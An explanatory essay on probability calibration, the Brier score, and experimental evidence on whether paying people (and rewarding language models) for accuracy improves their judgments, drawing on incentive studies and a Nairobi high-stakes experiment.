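# When paying for calibration changes judgments: evidence from people and from language models

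## What calibration is and what a payment for it could change

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a judge states match how often the judged things turn out to be true. The judge can be a weather forecaster, a doctor, a student taking a quiz, or a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in text). In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) define a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, the share of true propositions among those assigned a given probability equals that probability. For example, 80% of the statements a judge calls 80% likely should be true. If only 70% are true, the judge is overconfident, and if 95% are true, the judge is underconfident. Miscalibration shows only across many judgments, because even a calibrated judge will be wrong about one in five of the statements they call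 80% likely.

The idea comes from weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had weighted by how certain he was. The predictions he had marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for those he had marked "doubtful". When Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the research seventy years later, they found that practised weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and that most other people were overconfident on most tasks. They found little research on how to reduce overconfidence.

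Calibration is inconsistently measured in language models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked through the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of tests of ability and safety but none on calibration. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. They argue that calibration matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them gives lower confidence on its errors. This is a good argument, but it concerns whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is a different property from calibration. A model that says "90%" after every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no indication of which answers are wrong.

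### Calibration and discrimination

The second property is discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists also call it resolution or sensitivity. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer got higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a judge who adds ten points to every stated probability becomes better or worse calibrated but keeps the same AUROC.

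Two measures compare stated confidence with accuracy. Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of answers that are right. It is easy to compute but can hide errors that cancel out. For example, a judge who is right 70% of the time throughout, but says 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, has an overconfidence of zero. Expected calibration error detects such errors. The analyst sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20%, and so on), takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The judge in this example has an expected calibration error of 0.20.

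Expected calibration error depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push it toward zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, an expected calibration error of zero with an AUROC of 0.5. A fall in calibration error, reported alone, is therefore weak evidence that judgment improved.

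### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a single score that would cover both properties and that forecasters could not game. He wrote that the scoring systems of his day might tempt a forecaster into "hedging" or "playing the system", forecasting something other than what he thought would occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averaging over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. His original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no questions counts the squared gap once and runs from 0 to 1.

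Suppose the true probability is p and the judge states q. With probability p the score is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Once the answer is chosen, the judge cannot change p(1 − p). The other term is a square, so it reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. Stating the true probability therefore gives the best expected score. Any payment or reward rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

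The squaring matters because a penalty equal to the plain gap between probability and outcome would pay people to exaggerate. Under that rule, a judge who believes an event is 60% likely would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 60% and only 0.40 by reporting 100%.

The algebra also shows that a misstatement raises the expected score by (q − p)². If an experimenter pays a dollar minus the score, a judge who says 90% when the truth is 60% loses nine cents on average. A judge who says 70% loses only one cent, so the payment gives little incentive to avoid small misstatements.

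### One hundred questions

Suppose a judge answers 100 open questions, gets 60 right, and states 90% confidence in every answer. The 60 right answers each score 0.01 and the 40 wrong ones each score 0.81, for an average of 0.33. If the judge states 60% confidence every time instead, the right answers each score 0.16 and the wrong ones 0.36, and the average drops to 0.24, even though the answers are the same and the judge has learned nothing more about any question.

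Now suppose the judge can tell two kinds of question apart. The answers are right 90% of the time on 50 of the questions and 30% of the time on the other 50, so the total is still 60 right answers (45 plus 15). If the judge says "90%" on the first kind and "30%" on the second, the judge scores 0.15.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
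|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% every time | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% or 30%, by kind of question | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The meteorologist Allan Murphy's formula, which Lichtenstein and colleagues present in their review, splits the Brier score into a knowledge term, plus a miscalibration term, minus a discrimination term. The knowledge term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row. Saying "90%" every time adds 0.09 for miscalibration, and telling the questions apart subtracts 0.09. A judge paid by Brier score therefore gains as much from replacing "90%" with a calibrated constant as from telling the questions apart, although the first is far easier.

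Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, called the ability to tell cases apart "the heart of forecasting skill" and complained that research dwelt on calibration at its expense. He also showed how raw Brier scores, where lower is better, mislead when the questions differ. One diagnostician might score 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have the disease, and another 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Stating the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 in the first, easier group and about 0.25 in the second, harder one, so the first diagnostician did worse than this constant forecast and the second did slightly better. Comparing raw scores requires the same care when an experiment pays one group and not another, or when a model's accuracy rises during training.

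### Report, effort and skill

A payment for calibration could change this judge's report, effort, or skill. The report is the number the judge states for a given state of knowledge. Effort is the work the judge puts into one judgment, such as rereading the question, checking a sum, or looking for a reason the answer might be wrong. Skill is the knowledge and methods the judge brings to the task, which Camerer and Hogarth (1999) call cognitive capital in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*.

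A judge who moves from a constant 90% to a constant 60% is changing the report. This requires knowing the overall hit rate, but nothing about any single question. Yates noted that even the overall rate is not always easy to know, since a banker can put a sensible constant on loan defaults where most people could not. Computer scientists make the same kind of adjustment to models mechanically through temperature scaling, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses as a baseline. They rescale all of an image classifier's internal scores by one number, chosen on held-out data. This improves calibration without changing how many images the classifier gets right.

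A change to the sorted answers, 90% on some and 30% on others, is harder to interpret. The judge may have felt the difference all along and said "90%" out of habit or pride, in which case only the report changed. Or the judge may have started checking each answer, or learned which topics were tricky. The scores would be the same in each case, so an experimenter needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as response times or a later test with the payment removed.

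Calibration can even improve without any change in stated confidence. If the judge who always says "90%" studies and gets 80 questions right, overconfidence falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score to 0.17. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment by Stuart Oskamp that improved calibration by raising accuracy in one group and lowering confidence in another. Psychology undergraduates read personality-test profiles of hospital patients, decided whether each man had come in for psychiatric or medical reasons, and stated their confidence. Oskamp then split them into two matched groups. One group received four simple rules for classifying profiles, and feedback on right and wrong answers. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% and its average confidence stayed at 78%. The other group saw its own calibration results and discussed how to improve them. Its confidence fell from 78% to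 74% and its accuracy stayed at 68%. Calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.10 in the group that learned the rules, and from 0.15 to 0.11 in the group that learned about its calibration. The treatment was instruction rather than money, and the groups were small (28 students in all). Still, the two groups' calibration scores improved by similar amounts, and those scores alone don't show that one group became more accurate while the other became less confident.

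For every experiment that follows, on people or on models, the question is therefore whether the payment changed the report, the effort or the skill.

### How a language model learns from examples and from rewards

In a language model, effort is the reasoning text it produces before it answers, and skill lies in its parameters, the numbers that determine how probable each possible next piece of text is. Fine-tuning means adjusting those parameters in a model that already works. In one method, researchers write questions with the answers they want, and a training program shifts the parameters to make those answers more likely. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked the model each training question ten times and took its most frequent answer, right or wrong. They counted how many of the ten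 samples agreed with that answer and looked up how often answers with that much agreement were correct. Each training example then read "The answer is [answer] and my confidence score is [accuracy]", with a little random noise added to the accuracy.

The look-up step changed only the confidence the model reported. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped it and trained GPT-4.1-mini to state the raw agreement among its ten samples, the model was overconfident because the samples often agreed on a wrong answer. With the step included, expected calibration error was 0.27 lower, but AUROC was practically the same, meaning the model separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well either way.

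A model's stated confidence can also be less reliable than signals inside the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from a forecasting model's internal activity whether its forecast was correct. The probes' probabilities were much better calibrated than the ones the model stated. Part of that gain may be rescaling, because the researchers fitted the probes to known outcomes, but the result suggests that a model could state better-calibrated confidence without knowing more.

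In reinforcement learning, the other kind of fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples. A program gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that earned more reward more likely. This is the closest equivalent to a payment. An experimenter who pays people by Brier score sets a rule that turns the stated probability and the outcome into money, but lets them decide which probability to state. A training reward is the same kind of rule and can use the same formula, whereas fine-tuning from examples is more like telling someone which probability to state.

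The standard reward for training models to reason, like a payment for correct answers alone, ignores confidence: a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The share of right answers rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they then asked the trained model for its confidence, its AUROC was 0.50 and its Brier score 0.37. Both scores match those of a judge who gets 63% of questions right and claims to be certain every time. To fix this, they subtracted the Brier score from the correctness reward, so that a confident error is penalized more than a doubtful one.

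## Seventy-four paid experiments: when more effort improves judgment

Economists usually pay participants in their experiments for good performance, because they assume that people work harder for money and that harder work gives better answers. Psychologists are more inclined to assume that volunteers already try, and that trying harder won't give people a method they lack. Camerer and Hogarth collected 74 experiments to see which side the evidence favored. The experiments compared people who earned nothing, a little, or more for good performance, on tasks from memorizing lists to bidding in auctions. By their count, five concerned probability judgments.

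They say they did not sample studies at random. They took the studies they already knew of and added every article published in four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998 that varied incentives. To be included, a study had to vary pay substantially among its participants and report the results in enough detail to classify. They counted how often pay helped, hurt or made no difference to average performance. They acknowledge that such a count can mislead, because a small experiment may miss a real effect and be counted as "no effect". They invite readers to treat the review as "an informed essay or collection of conjectures".

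The most common result was no effect on average performance. Many of those cases come from bargaining games and markets, which have little to do with calibration. But pay often reduced the spread of answers. In one experiment, people bid for a ticket worth $3, and a much larger penalty for a bad bid halved the standard deviation of the bids but barely changed the average. In a task scored by squared error, like the Brier score, that alone would count as an improvement, because squaring gives large errors the most weight.

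### Capital, labor and production

Camerer and Hogarth borrow three terms from the economics of factories to explain why pay works on some tasks and not on others. Labor is effort, capital is skill, and production is the way a particular task turns the two into good answers. In one of their examples, a traveler must find the cheapest route through a network of stops. Listing every route and adding up the costs takes a lot of labor, but a person who knows to work backward from the destination gets the same answer with much less. Pay may motivate someone to finish the list, but it is unlikely to help them learn the backward method within an hour.

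A payment therefore improves judgment only if it makes people work harder and the harder work improves their answers. Most experiments last one to three hours, which is too short for people to build up much skill, so the experiments test the effect of extra effort when skill is fixed. Camerer and Hogarth warn that such short experiments may understate the effect of incentives over months or years, when people can practice, take classes or ask for advice.

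In *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance*, the accounting researchers Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) use the same two links and divide effort further, into what people work on, how long they work, how intensely they work and how much effort they spend looking for a better method. Looking for a better method tends to lower performance at first and raise it later.

### Tasks on which effort pays

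Robert Libby and Marlys Lipe (1992) gave auditing students a list of 28 internal controls, the routine safeguards an auditor looks for in a company, such as keeping spoiled checks on file. Some students received a flat $2. Others also earned ten cents for each control they remembered, with a $5 bonus for the top five. The students paid for performance worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 controls, against 9.8 for the others. But when they had to pick out the controls from a new list that included false ones, they did hardly any better (16.3 against 15.8). Persistence helps people search their memory, but it helps less with recognition because an item on a list mostly either looks familiar or doesn't.

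Judging one's own confidence could resemble recall when a person searches for reasons an answer might be wrong, and recognition when a person relies on a feeling of familiarity. If so, pay should help more when people search for reasons than when they rely on familiarity.

*Capital and Labor Effects in a Recall Task* (Rydval, 2005) reanalyzed Libby and Lipe's raw data on 117 students. The flat-fee group recalled 9.8 controls on average, compared with 12.3 for a group told about the incentive before studying the list and 11.6 for a group told only after studying, just before the recall test. Most of the gain therefore didn't require students to study differently.

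Daniel Kahneman and Scott Peavler (1969) found physical signs that people made more effort when they could earn more. They played people a tape of eight pairs of digits and nouns, such as "3-frogs", and later asked for the noun that went with each digit. Some nouns were worth five cents and others one cent. Pupils widen with mental effort, and they widened from 3.99 to 4.04 millimeters for the five-cent nouns and from 3.97 to 3.98 for the one-cent nouns. People remembered 55% of the five-cent nouns and 18% of the one-cent nouns.

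However, the same people were learning both kinds of noun, so some of that large gap may have come from shifting attention away from the lower-paid nouns. An experiment by Timothy Salthouse and colleagues (1984) shows how large the effect of such a shift can be. People had to remember two sequences at once, and the experimenters divided a fixed four cents between the sequences. Recall was 20% for a sequence worth nothing and 80% for a sequence worth all four cents. Paying for some judgments can therefore improve them while worsening others, without any increase in total effort.

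### The same effort with different skill

Vidya Awasthi and Jamie Pratt (1990) gave people problems that often produce well-known errors, such as rating a combination of two things as more likely than one of them alone, or letting money already spent sway a decision. Participants who earned about $2.40 (in 1997 dollars) for each right answer spent 5.7 minutes on the problems, and those with nothing at stake spent 4.2. The paid group's error rate was only slightly lower, 41% compared with 46%. But among people who scored high on a test of "perceptual differentiation", which Camerer and Hogarth treat as one measure of intelligence, the error rate fell from 44% to 21%.

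Without pay, these high scorers had made almost as many errors as everyone else, so they evidently had an ability they didn't use until they were paid. According to Camerer and Hogarth, the others did not improve at all. But the averages imply that either the high scorers were at most about a fifth of the sample or the others got worse. Bonner and Sprinkle add that people worked longer when paid, whatever their skill, so the extra effort improved accuracy only for some.

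A much longer experiment found a less clear difference between skilled and less skilled people. Sarah Bonner and colleagues (2001) had people do mental multiplication for 90 hours over 12 weeks. Pay made everyone work longer, but only the skilled worked more intensely. Pay raised both measures of performance among the skilled and one among the less skilled.

Rydval looked for the same pattern among the auditing students by separating those with more accounting courses or any auditing experience from the rest. The more knowledgeable students recalled 10.3 controls for a flat fee, 13.2 when they knew about the incentive pay from the start, and 14.3 when they learned of it just before recall. The less knowledgeable students recalled 8.9, 11.1 and 7.5 in the same conditions. Only the more knowledgeable students' gains were statistically significant, but Rydval cautions that the two groups' responses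 to pay did not differ significantly. The contrast comes mostly from the late announcement, since both groups gained between two and three controls when they knew about the pay before they studied.

### Room to improve

Money cannot improve answers that are already nearly all correct. In another experiment from Kahneman's laboratory, people heard four digits and repeated them with 0 or 1 added to each. Higher pay widened their pupils, which showed they were working harder, but their accuracy, already 88% at the lower rate, did not improve. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. In a floor effect, the task is so hard that extra work doesn't help most people. Camerer and Hogarth, who mostly swap the two terms, give the example of a too-difficult puzzle about bidding for a company when the seller knows its value and the buyer doesn't. Playing for real money didn't change the typical bid but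 made bids more scattered, because few people can work out the best one.

Pay can also fail because extra accuracy earns so little. Under the Brier score, for example, correcting a small misstatement of a probability barely raises the expected payment. Volunteers may also already be trying as hard as they can out of interest or pride.

Camerer and Hogarth noticed that a disproportionate number of the effects came from paying people something rather than nothing. Experiments that started with modest pay and multiplied it by 2, 4 or 20 more often found no change. James Riedel and colleagues (1988), for example, had people copy data from handwritten questionnaires. Those who could earn a bonus copied more and made fewer errors than those who couldn't, but a bonus five times as large worked no better than the smallest one. A likely reason is that a small sum is enough to make a casual participant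 concentrate, and after that their skill limits how well they do.

The pattern has exceptions. In one experiment, people repeatedly bet on which of two lights would come on. The best strategy is to bet on the more frequent light every time, but doing so is dull. People bet on that light in 70% of trials when unpaid, 77% when paid some money, and 93% when they could also lose money. Their choices kept improving as the incentives grew, perhaps because the obstacle was boredom rather than difficulty. The pattern also rests on a rough comparison, since "low" pay in one study could exceed "high" pay in another. Even so, Camerer and Hogarth doubted that very large stakes would remove people's errors of reasoning, a conjecture that economists later tested in Nairobi with stakes of about a month's income.

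### Paying people to abandon a good rule

In a few experiments, pay made performance worse. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict from grades which of 20 students had won honors. They gave people a simple formula, told them it was right 70% of the time, and warned that it would be hard to beat. According to Camerer and Hogarth, unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66% right, while those who earned ten cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Camerer and Hogarth's summary table also shows a loss, but its size is uncertain because the table gives different figures (70% without pay, 64% with pay for each prediction, and 66% with a prize for the best of 16 people).

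A little algebra shows how few departures from the formula it takes. Suppose a person overrides the formula on a share s of the cases and has no knack for spotting its mistakes. An overridden answer is right only when the formula is wrong, which is 30% of the time, so the person's accuracy is

0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.7 − 0.4s.

An accuracy of 66% corresponds to overriding the formula on two of the 20 students, and 63% to overriding it on three or four. Overriding improves accuracy only if the person picks cases in which the formula is wrong more than half the time. Always stating one's overall hit rate as one's confidence is a similar rule. A judge who departs from it without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones will get a worse Brier score.

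Robert Ashton (1990) found that the same payment could help or hurt, depending on whether people had a score that summarized the evidence. His participants predicted companies' bond ratings from three financial measures, and the best two of 51 people won about $120 each in 1997 dollars. Among people without the score, the chance of a prize raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58. Among people with the score, it lowered the average from 6.38 to 6.04.

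The prize may explain some of this loss. When everyone has the same score to go by, those who follow it will tie, so a participant who wants to finish in the top two has to gamble on departing from it. But the prize cannot fully explain the results of Arkes and colleagues, whose participants did worse even when they earned money for each prediction and had nobody to beat. Camerer and Hogarth interpret the departures as misplaced effort, but the experiment did not measure effort directly.

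A later experiment found the opposite. Neumann and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict how well university applicants would do in their first year. *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) reports that participants with a financial incentive departed less from an efficient decision rule than participants without one. Evidently, money does not always drive people away from formulas. It may make them rely more on whichever approach they already believe will earn more, and people differ in how far they trust a formula over their own judgment. This would explain both results, though neither experiment establishes it.

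### How severely to punish an error

The designer of a payment must also choose how much an error costs. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, varied this in five experiments with a computer game. On each trial the player saw a number W and answered with a number Q between 1 and 1,000. The best answer, D, was close to 20W − 1,020, but players did not know this. They saw only a score:

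points = 500 − a(Q − D)²

The penalty is a squared error, as in the Brier score, and the constant a sets how severe it is. The experimenters told players to earn as many points as they could, but not how the game calculated points. In the first experiment, 121 people played two rounds of 30 trials under a lenient, an intermediate or an exacting penalty. Half of them could earn one cent for each point their average score was above zero, up to $5 a round. The table converts the results into the average distance between Q and D, so smaller numbers are better.

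| Penalty | Points after a miss of 50 | Average miss without pay | Average miss with pay | Players with a positive average score in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (a = 0.01) | 475 | 211 | 141 | 68% |
| Intermediate (a = 0.05) | 375 | 144 | 149 | 46% |
| Exacting (a = 0.50) | −750 | 181 | 199 | 5% |

Pay cut the average miss by a third under the lenient penalty but made no significant difference under the other two. Camerer and Hogarth's review lists the exacting condition among the cases in which incentives hurt, but the rise in the average miss from 181 to 199 was not statistically significant by itself. There is firmer evidence that the effect of pay depended on how severe the penalty was.

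Hogarth and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people keep their method after a good score and apply it more carefully, but try something else after a bad one. Money strengthens both reactions, so it should steady players who see mostly good scores and unsettle players who see mostly bad ones. The players' consistency fits this account. In round two under the lenient penalty, paid players' answers scattered about half as much around their own pattern as unpaid players' answers did (a standard deviation of 74 against 140). Under the exacting penalty, paid players' answers scattered slightly more (150 against 137). Pay had no significant effect on how long people took, so it seems to have changed how they used their effort more than how much they exerted. The researchers also looked for signs that players facing hopeless scores had given up, and found none.

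In a second experiment, the researchers used targets instead of money to vary players' motivation. They gave players a false figure for the typical student's score, either very high or very low. High targets helped under the lenient penalty and hurt under the exacting one, but the interaction was significant only in the first round.

A third experiment changed the payment so that everyone earned something and better players earned more. Paid players took longer (29 minutes against 21 in the first round), but the effect of payment on accuracy disappeared. Hogarth and colleagues conclude that a payment needs a sharp line between success and failure to affect performance. This is a problem for anyone who wants to pay for calibration, because a payment of a dollar minus the Brier score is also graded and has no such line.

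Information improved players' judgments more than money did. In the last experiment, players saw the correct answer as well as their score after each trial. Under the lenient penalty without pay, the average miss in round two was 46, compared with 186 in the first experiment. Pay no longer made a significant difference, and the exacting penalty now produced better results than the lenient one. But the researchers had excluded 11 of the 90 players as outliers, ten of whom had faced the exacting penalty, so that penalty's advantage is less certain than the benefit of seeing the answer.

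Players could also gain skill without trying to score points. In the fourth experiment, the experimenters told one group to spend two rounds finding out how the game worked and not to worry about their scores. When all groups then played a third round for money, this group missed by 103 on average, compared with 115 for people who had played for money from the start and 141 for people who had spent the first two rounds playing for points without pay. The group told to learn could also explain the game better, but it had taken about 54% longer than the others.

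### Which tasks respond to pay

Sarah Bonner and colleagues (2000) reviewed 131 experiments and compared types of task. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Bröder and colleagues, that pay is less likely to help with judgment and choice than with vigilance and detection (such as spotting typing errors), memory, or clerical and production work. An earlier version of their review, described by Camerer and Hogarth, ranked problem solving last, with essentially no benefit from pay. Roughly, pay helped less with tasks that needed more skill. However, *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014), a later pooled analysis, found smaller effects on less complex tasks.

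Camerer and Hogarth, by contrast, write that incentives have their largest effects in judgment and decision tasks. The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because they compare judgment with different tasks. Incentives affect judgment more than they affect bargaining or choices between gambles, but less than they affect proofreading.

The few experiments on probability judgments are the closest in this literature to calibration, and their results are mixed. David Grether offered people $10 for correctly choosing the more likely of two events from sample evidence. Errors fell from 12% to 4%, though people still misused the evidence in much the same ways. William Wright and Urton Anderson (1989) showed people an arbitrary number before asking for a probability. Without pay, those who saw a high number gave probabilities 0.235 higher than those who saw a low one, and a chance of a prize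 reduced the gap to 0.160. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues (1993) scored people's probability judgments with a proper scoring rule and found no significant difference in accuracy between those who could win a bonus and those who couldn't.

Wright and Mohamed Aboul-Ezz (1988) asked students to estimate how the ages, test scores and starting salaries of recent business graduates were distributed. Students whose pay depended on a proper scoring rule had an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.07 for the other students. But the experimenters explained the scoring rule only to the students they paid, so either the money or the explanation could have produced the improvement. Camerer and Hogarth propose separating the two effects by adding one group that receives feedback from the scoring rule without any money, and another that earns money for accuracy without hearing about the rule.

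## The Nairobi experiment: a month's income for the right answer

Most of the payments in Camerer and Hogarth's review were small, which leaves open whether people would reason better if a lot of money depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where a research budget could cover bonuses worth a month's income. The standard bonus for a right answer was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), and the very high one was 13,000 ($130). The median student had an income of 12,000 shillings a month and spent 10,000.

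Each student first answered two questions for a flat payment, before hearing that any bonus was possible. They then answered two questions on a different topic, with one of the two bonuses at stake. The researchers picked one of these two questions at random and paid the bonus if the student had answered it correctly.

The researchers randomized only whether the bonus was standard or very high. The unpaid questions always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain any difference between paid and unpaid answers. Everyone in a session got the same bonus, because the lab worried that students would compare their payments. The standard errors allow for similarities between one student's answers, but not between students in the same session, so they may be somewhat too small.

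### Four biases in six tasks

In the mammography problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive test to have cancer?

Imagine 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and eight of them test positive. Of the other 990, 9.6% (about 95) also test positive. The probability of cancer given a positive test is therefore

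8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

Most people give a much higher figure, and some say 80%, because they neglect how rare the disease is, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. An answer of 80% is also poorly calibrated, since only about 8% of the women given that estimate have cancer. Under the Brier score, it would add (0.80 − 0.078)², or 0.52, to the average penalty.

Enke and colleagues paid the bonus only to students who came within two percentage points of the correct answer, rather than paying by the Brier score. This gave the payment the sharp cutoff between success and failure that Hogarth and colleagues thought necessary.

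Students saw one base-rate problem in an abstract version, with percentages, and another in an intuitive version, with counts of people and a diagram. One problem was about mammography and the other was about drunk drivers.

The Wason selection task also came in two versions. In the abstract one, four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and a friend says that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. To test this, a student must turn over the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one, which cannot disprove the rule. In the intuitive version, the student checks whether anyone in a bar is drinking underage. The logic is the same, but it is much easier to see that the student should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

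The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 shillings, when it actually costs 5. About half of all answers to the experiment's two puzzles were the tempting one.

The last task measured anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The researchers used the last digit of each student's phone number to produce a number near 20 or near 80. They first asked a question such as whether light takes more or less than that many minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then asked for an exact estimate.

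### What the very high bonus changed

Students spent 39% longer on each question, an average of 72 extra seconds, for the very high bonus than for the standard one. The standard bonus made no detectable difference to the time they took. The table compares the two bonuses on the tasks with right and wrong answers. The last column gives the top of the 95% confidence interval, roughly the largest gain consistent with the data.

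| Task | Right answers, standard bonus | Extra seconds for very high bonus | Change in right answers (points) | Largest plausible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 56 | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 142 | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | 191 | +7.5 | 18 |
| Wason task, abstract | 19% | 52 | −4.8 | 3 |
| Wason task, intuitive | 59% | 29 | +2.8 | 14 |

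Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. It was about 0.20 standard deviations, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, so it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing six tasks. The very high bonus did not reduce anchoring. Raising the irrelevant number by 10 raised the average estimate by about 5 under both the standard and very high bonuses. Error rates under the very high bonus ranged from about 40% to 90% across the tasks.

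The bonus seems to have helped more on the intuitive versions than on the abstract ones, but the evidence is weak. Neither gain on an intuitive version was significant by itself, and Enke and colleagues call the pattern only "mildly suggestive". In the base-rate problems, the pattern also depends on the scoring method. They counted an answer as right if it was within five points of the correct one. When they measured the distance from the correct answer instead, the very high bonus brought no improvement in either version.

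These results surprised specialists. The researchers showed 45 experimental economists and 23 Harvard students how participants had performed without a bonus, asked them to predict performance with the standard and very high bonuses, and offered $100 for the best set of predictions. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by 25% with the standard bonus and by another 25% with the very high one. Pooled over the five tasks in the table, the very high bonus added 3.7 percentage points to an average of about 32%, an improvement of roughly 12% that was not statistically significant. Of the individual predictions, 56% fell outside the 95% confidence interval around the result, and nine in ten of those were too high.

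### Did the students lack motivation or a method?

Enke and colleagues conclude that most students lacked "the right way of looking at the problem" rather than effort. In their data, a student who spent an extra minute on a question was only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. At that rate, the 72 seconds that the very high bonus added should have raised accuracy by little more than a percentage point.

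The correlation alone is weak evidence, because people who find a problem hard may spend longer on it, which would hide a benefit of time. The randomized comparison is more convincing. On the abstract base-rate problems, the very high bonus led students to spend more than two extra minutes per question, but their accuracy did not rise. How easily an answer can be checked could explain the exception. A student who doubts the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle can check it by addition (10 plus 110 is 120, not 110), but no check that simple shows that 80% is the wrong answer to the mammography problem.

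The students' confidence is harder to interpret. At the end of the experiment they rated how sure they were of their answers from 0 to 7. Their ratings averaged 6.2 for the Cognitive Reflection Test and the Wason task, 5.3 for base rates and 4.6 for anchoring, and hardly changed with the size of the bonus. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students partly realized their extra work was not helping. But the students gave their highest ratings on tasks where well under half of the answers were right, so they do not seem to have realized that they lacked a method. The researchers also mention overconfidence as an explanation, since people who already feel sure have no reason to look for another approach. That fits the high ratings better, but it doesn't explain why the same students worked 39% longer.

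The ratings are inconclusive because nobody was paid for them and a scale from 0 to 7 does not give probabilities to compare with accuracy. How well people can tell whether they are right also varies from task to task. Enke, Graeber and Oprea studied 15 such tasks in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* and found that confidence was closely related to performance in some but not others.

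Money can also make people more cautious without making them more accurate. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could withhold judgment, an option the Nairobi students didn't have. Those who worked without AI advice withheld judgment more often when each question carried a payment, but they gave right answers no more often.

### No cure, but a small average gain

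Other researchers have pooled many smaller experiments and found that pay reduces errors of judgment a little. Yechiam (2024), in *Behavioral economics enhancers*, collects several of these analyses and reports their results as Cohen's d, the difference between the paid and unpaid averages divided by the standard deviation. Eight experiments with the Cognitive Reflection Test give a d of 0.21, and eleven on the conjunction fallacy (rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts) give 0.19. Two larger analyses of cognitive tasks in general put the effect of pay at 0.34 and 0.60, so judgment problems respond less to pay than most cognitive tasks do.

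An earlier analysis of the Cognitive Reflection Test, with 110 studies and more than 42,000 people, found no significant effect of pay. But it compared studies that paid participants with other studies that did not, and Yechiam objects that two of the "paid" studies did not strictly use money. Without those two, the effect is d = 0.20.

The anchoring estimate comes from 56 studies in which people priced products after seeing an arbitrary amount. The correlation between that amount and the price was 0.31 without incentives, 0.24 when the incentive applied to one item drawn at random, and 0.16 with full incentives. This too is a comparison across different studies. Pricing a product also differs from estimating a fact, which may be why the Nairobi students showed no such decline.

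It is unclear whether larger payments help more. Yechiam writes that payment size makes little difference, but in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection* (2023), Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the larger set of studies and found that payment size had a significant effect.

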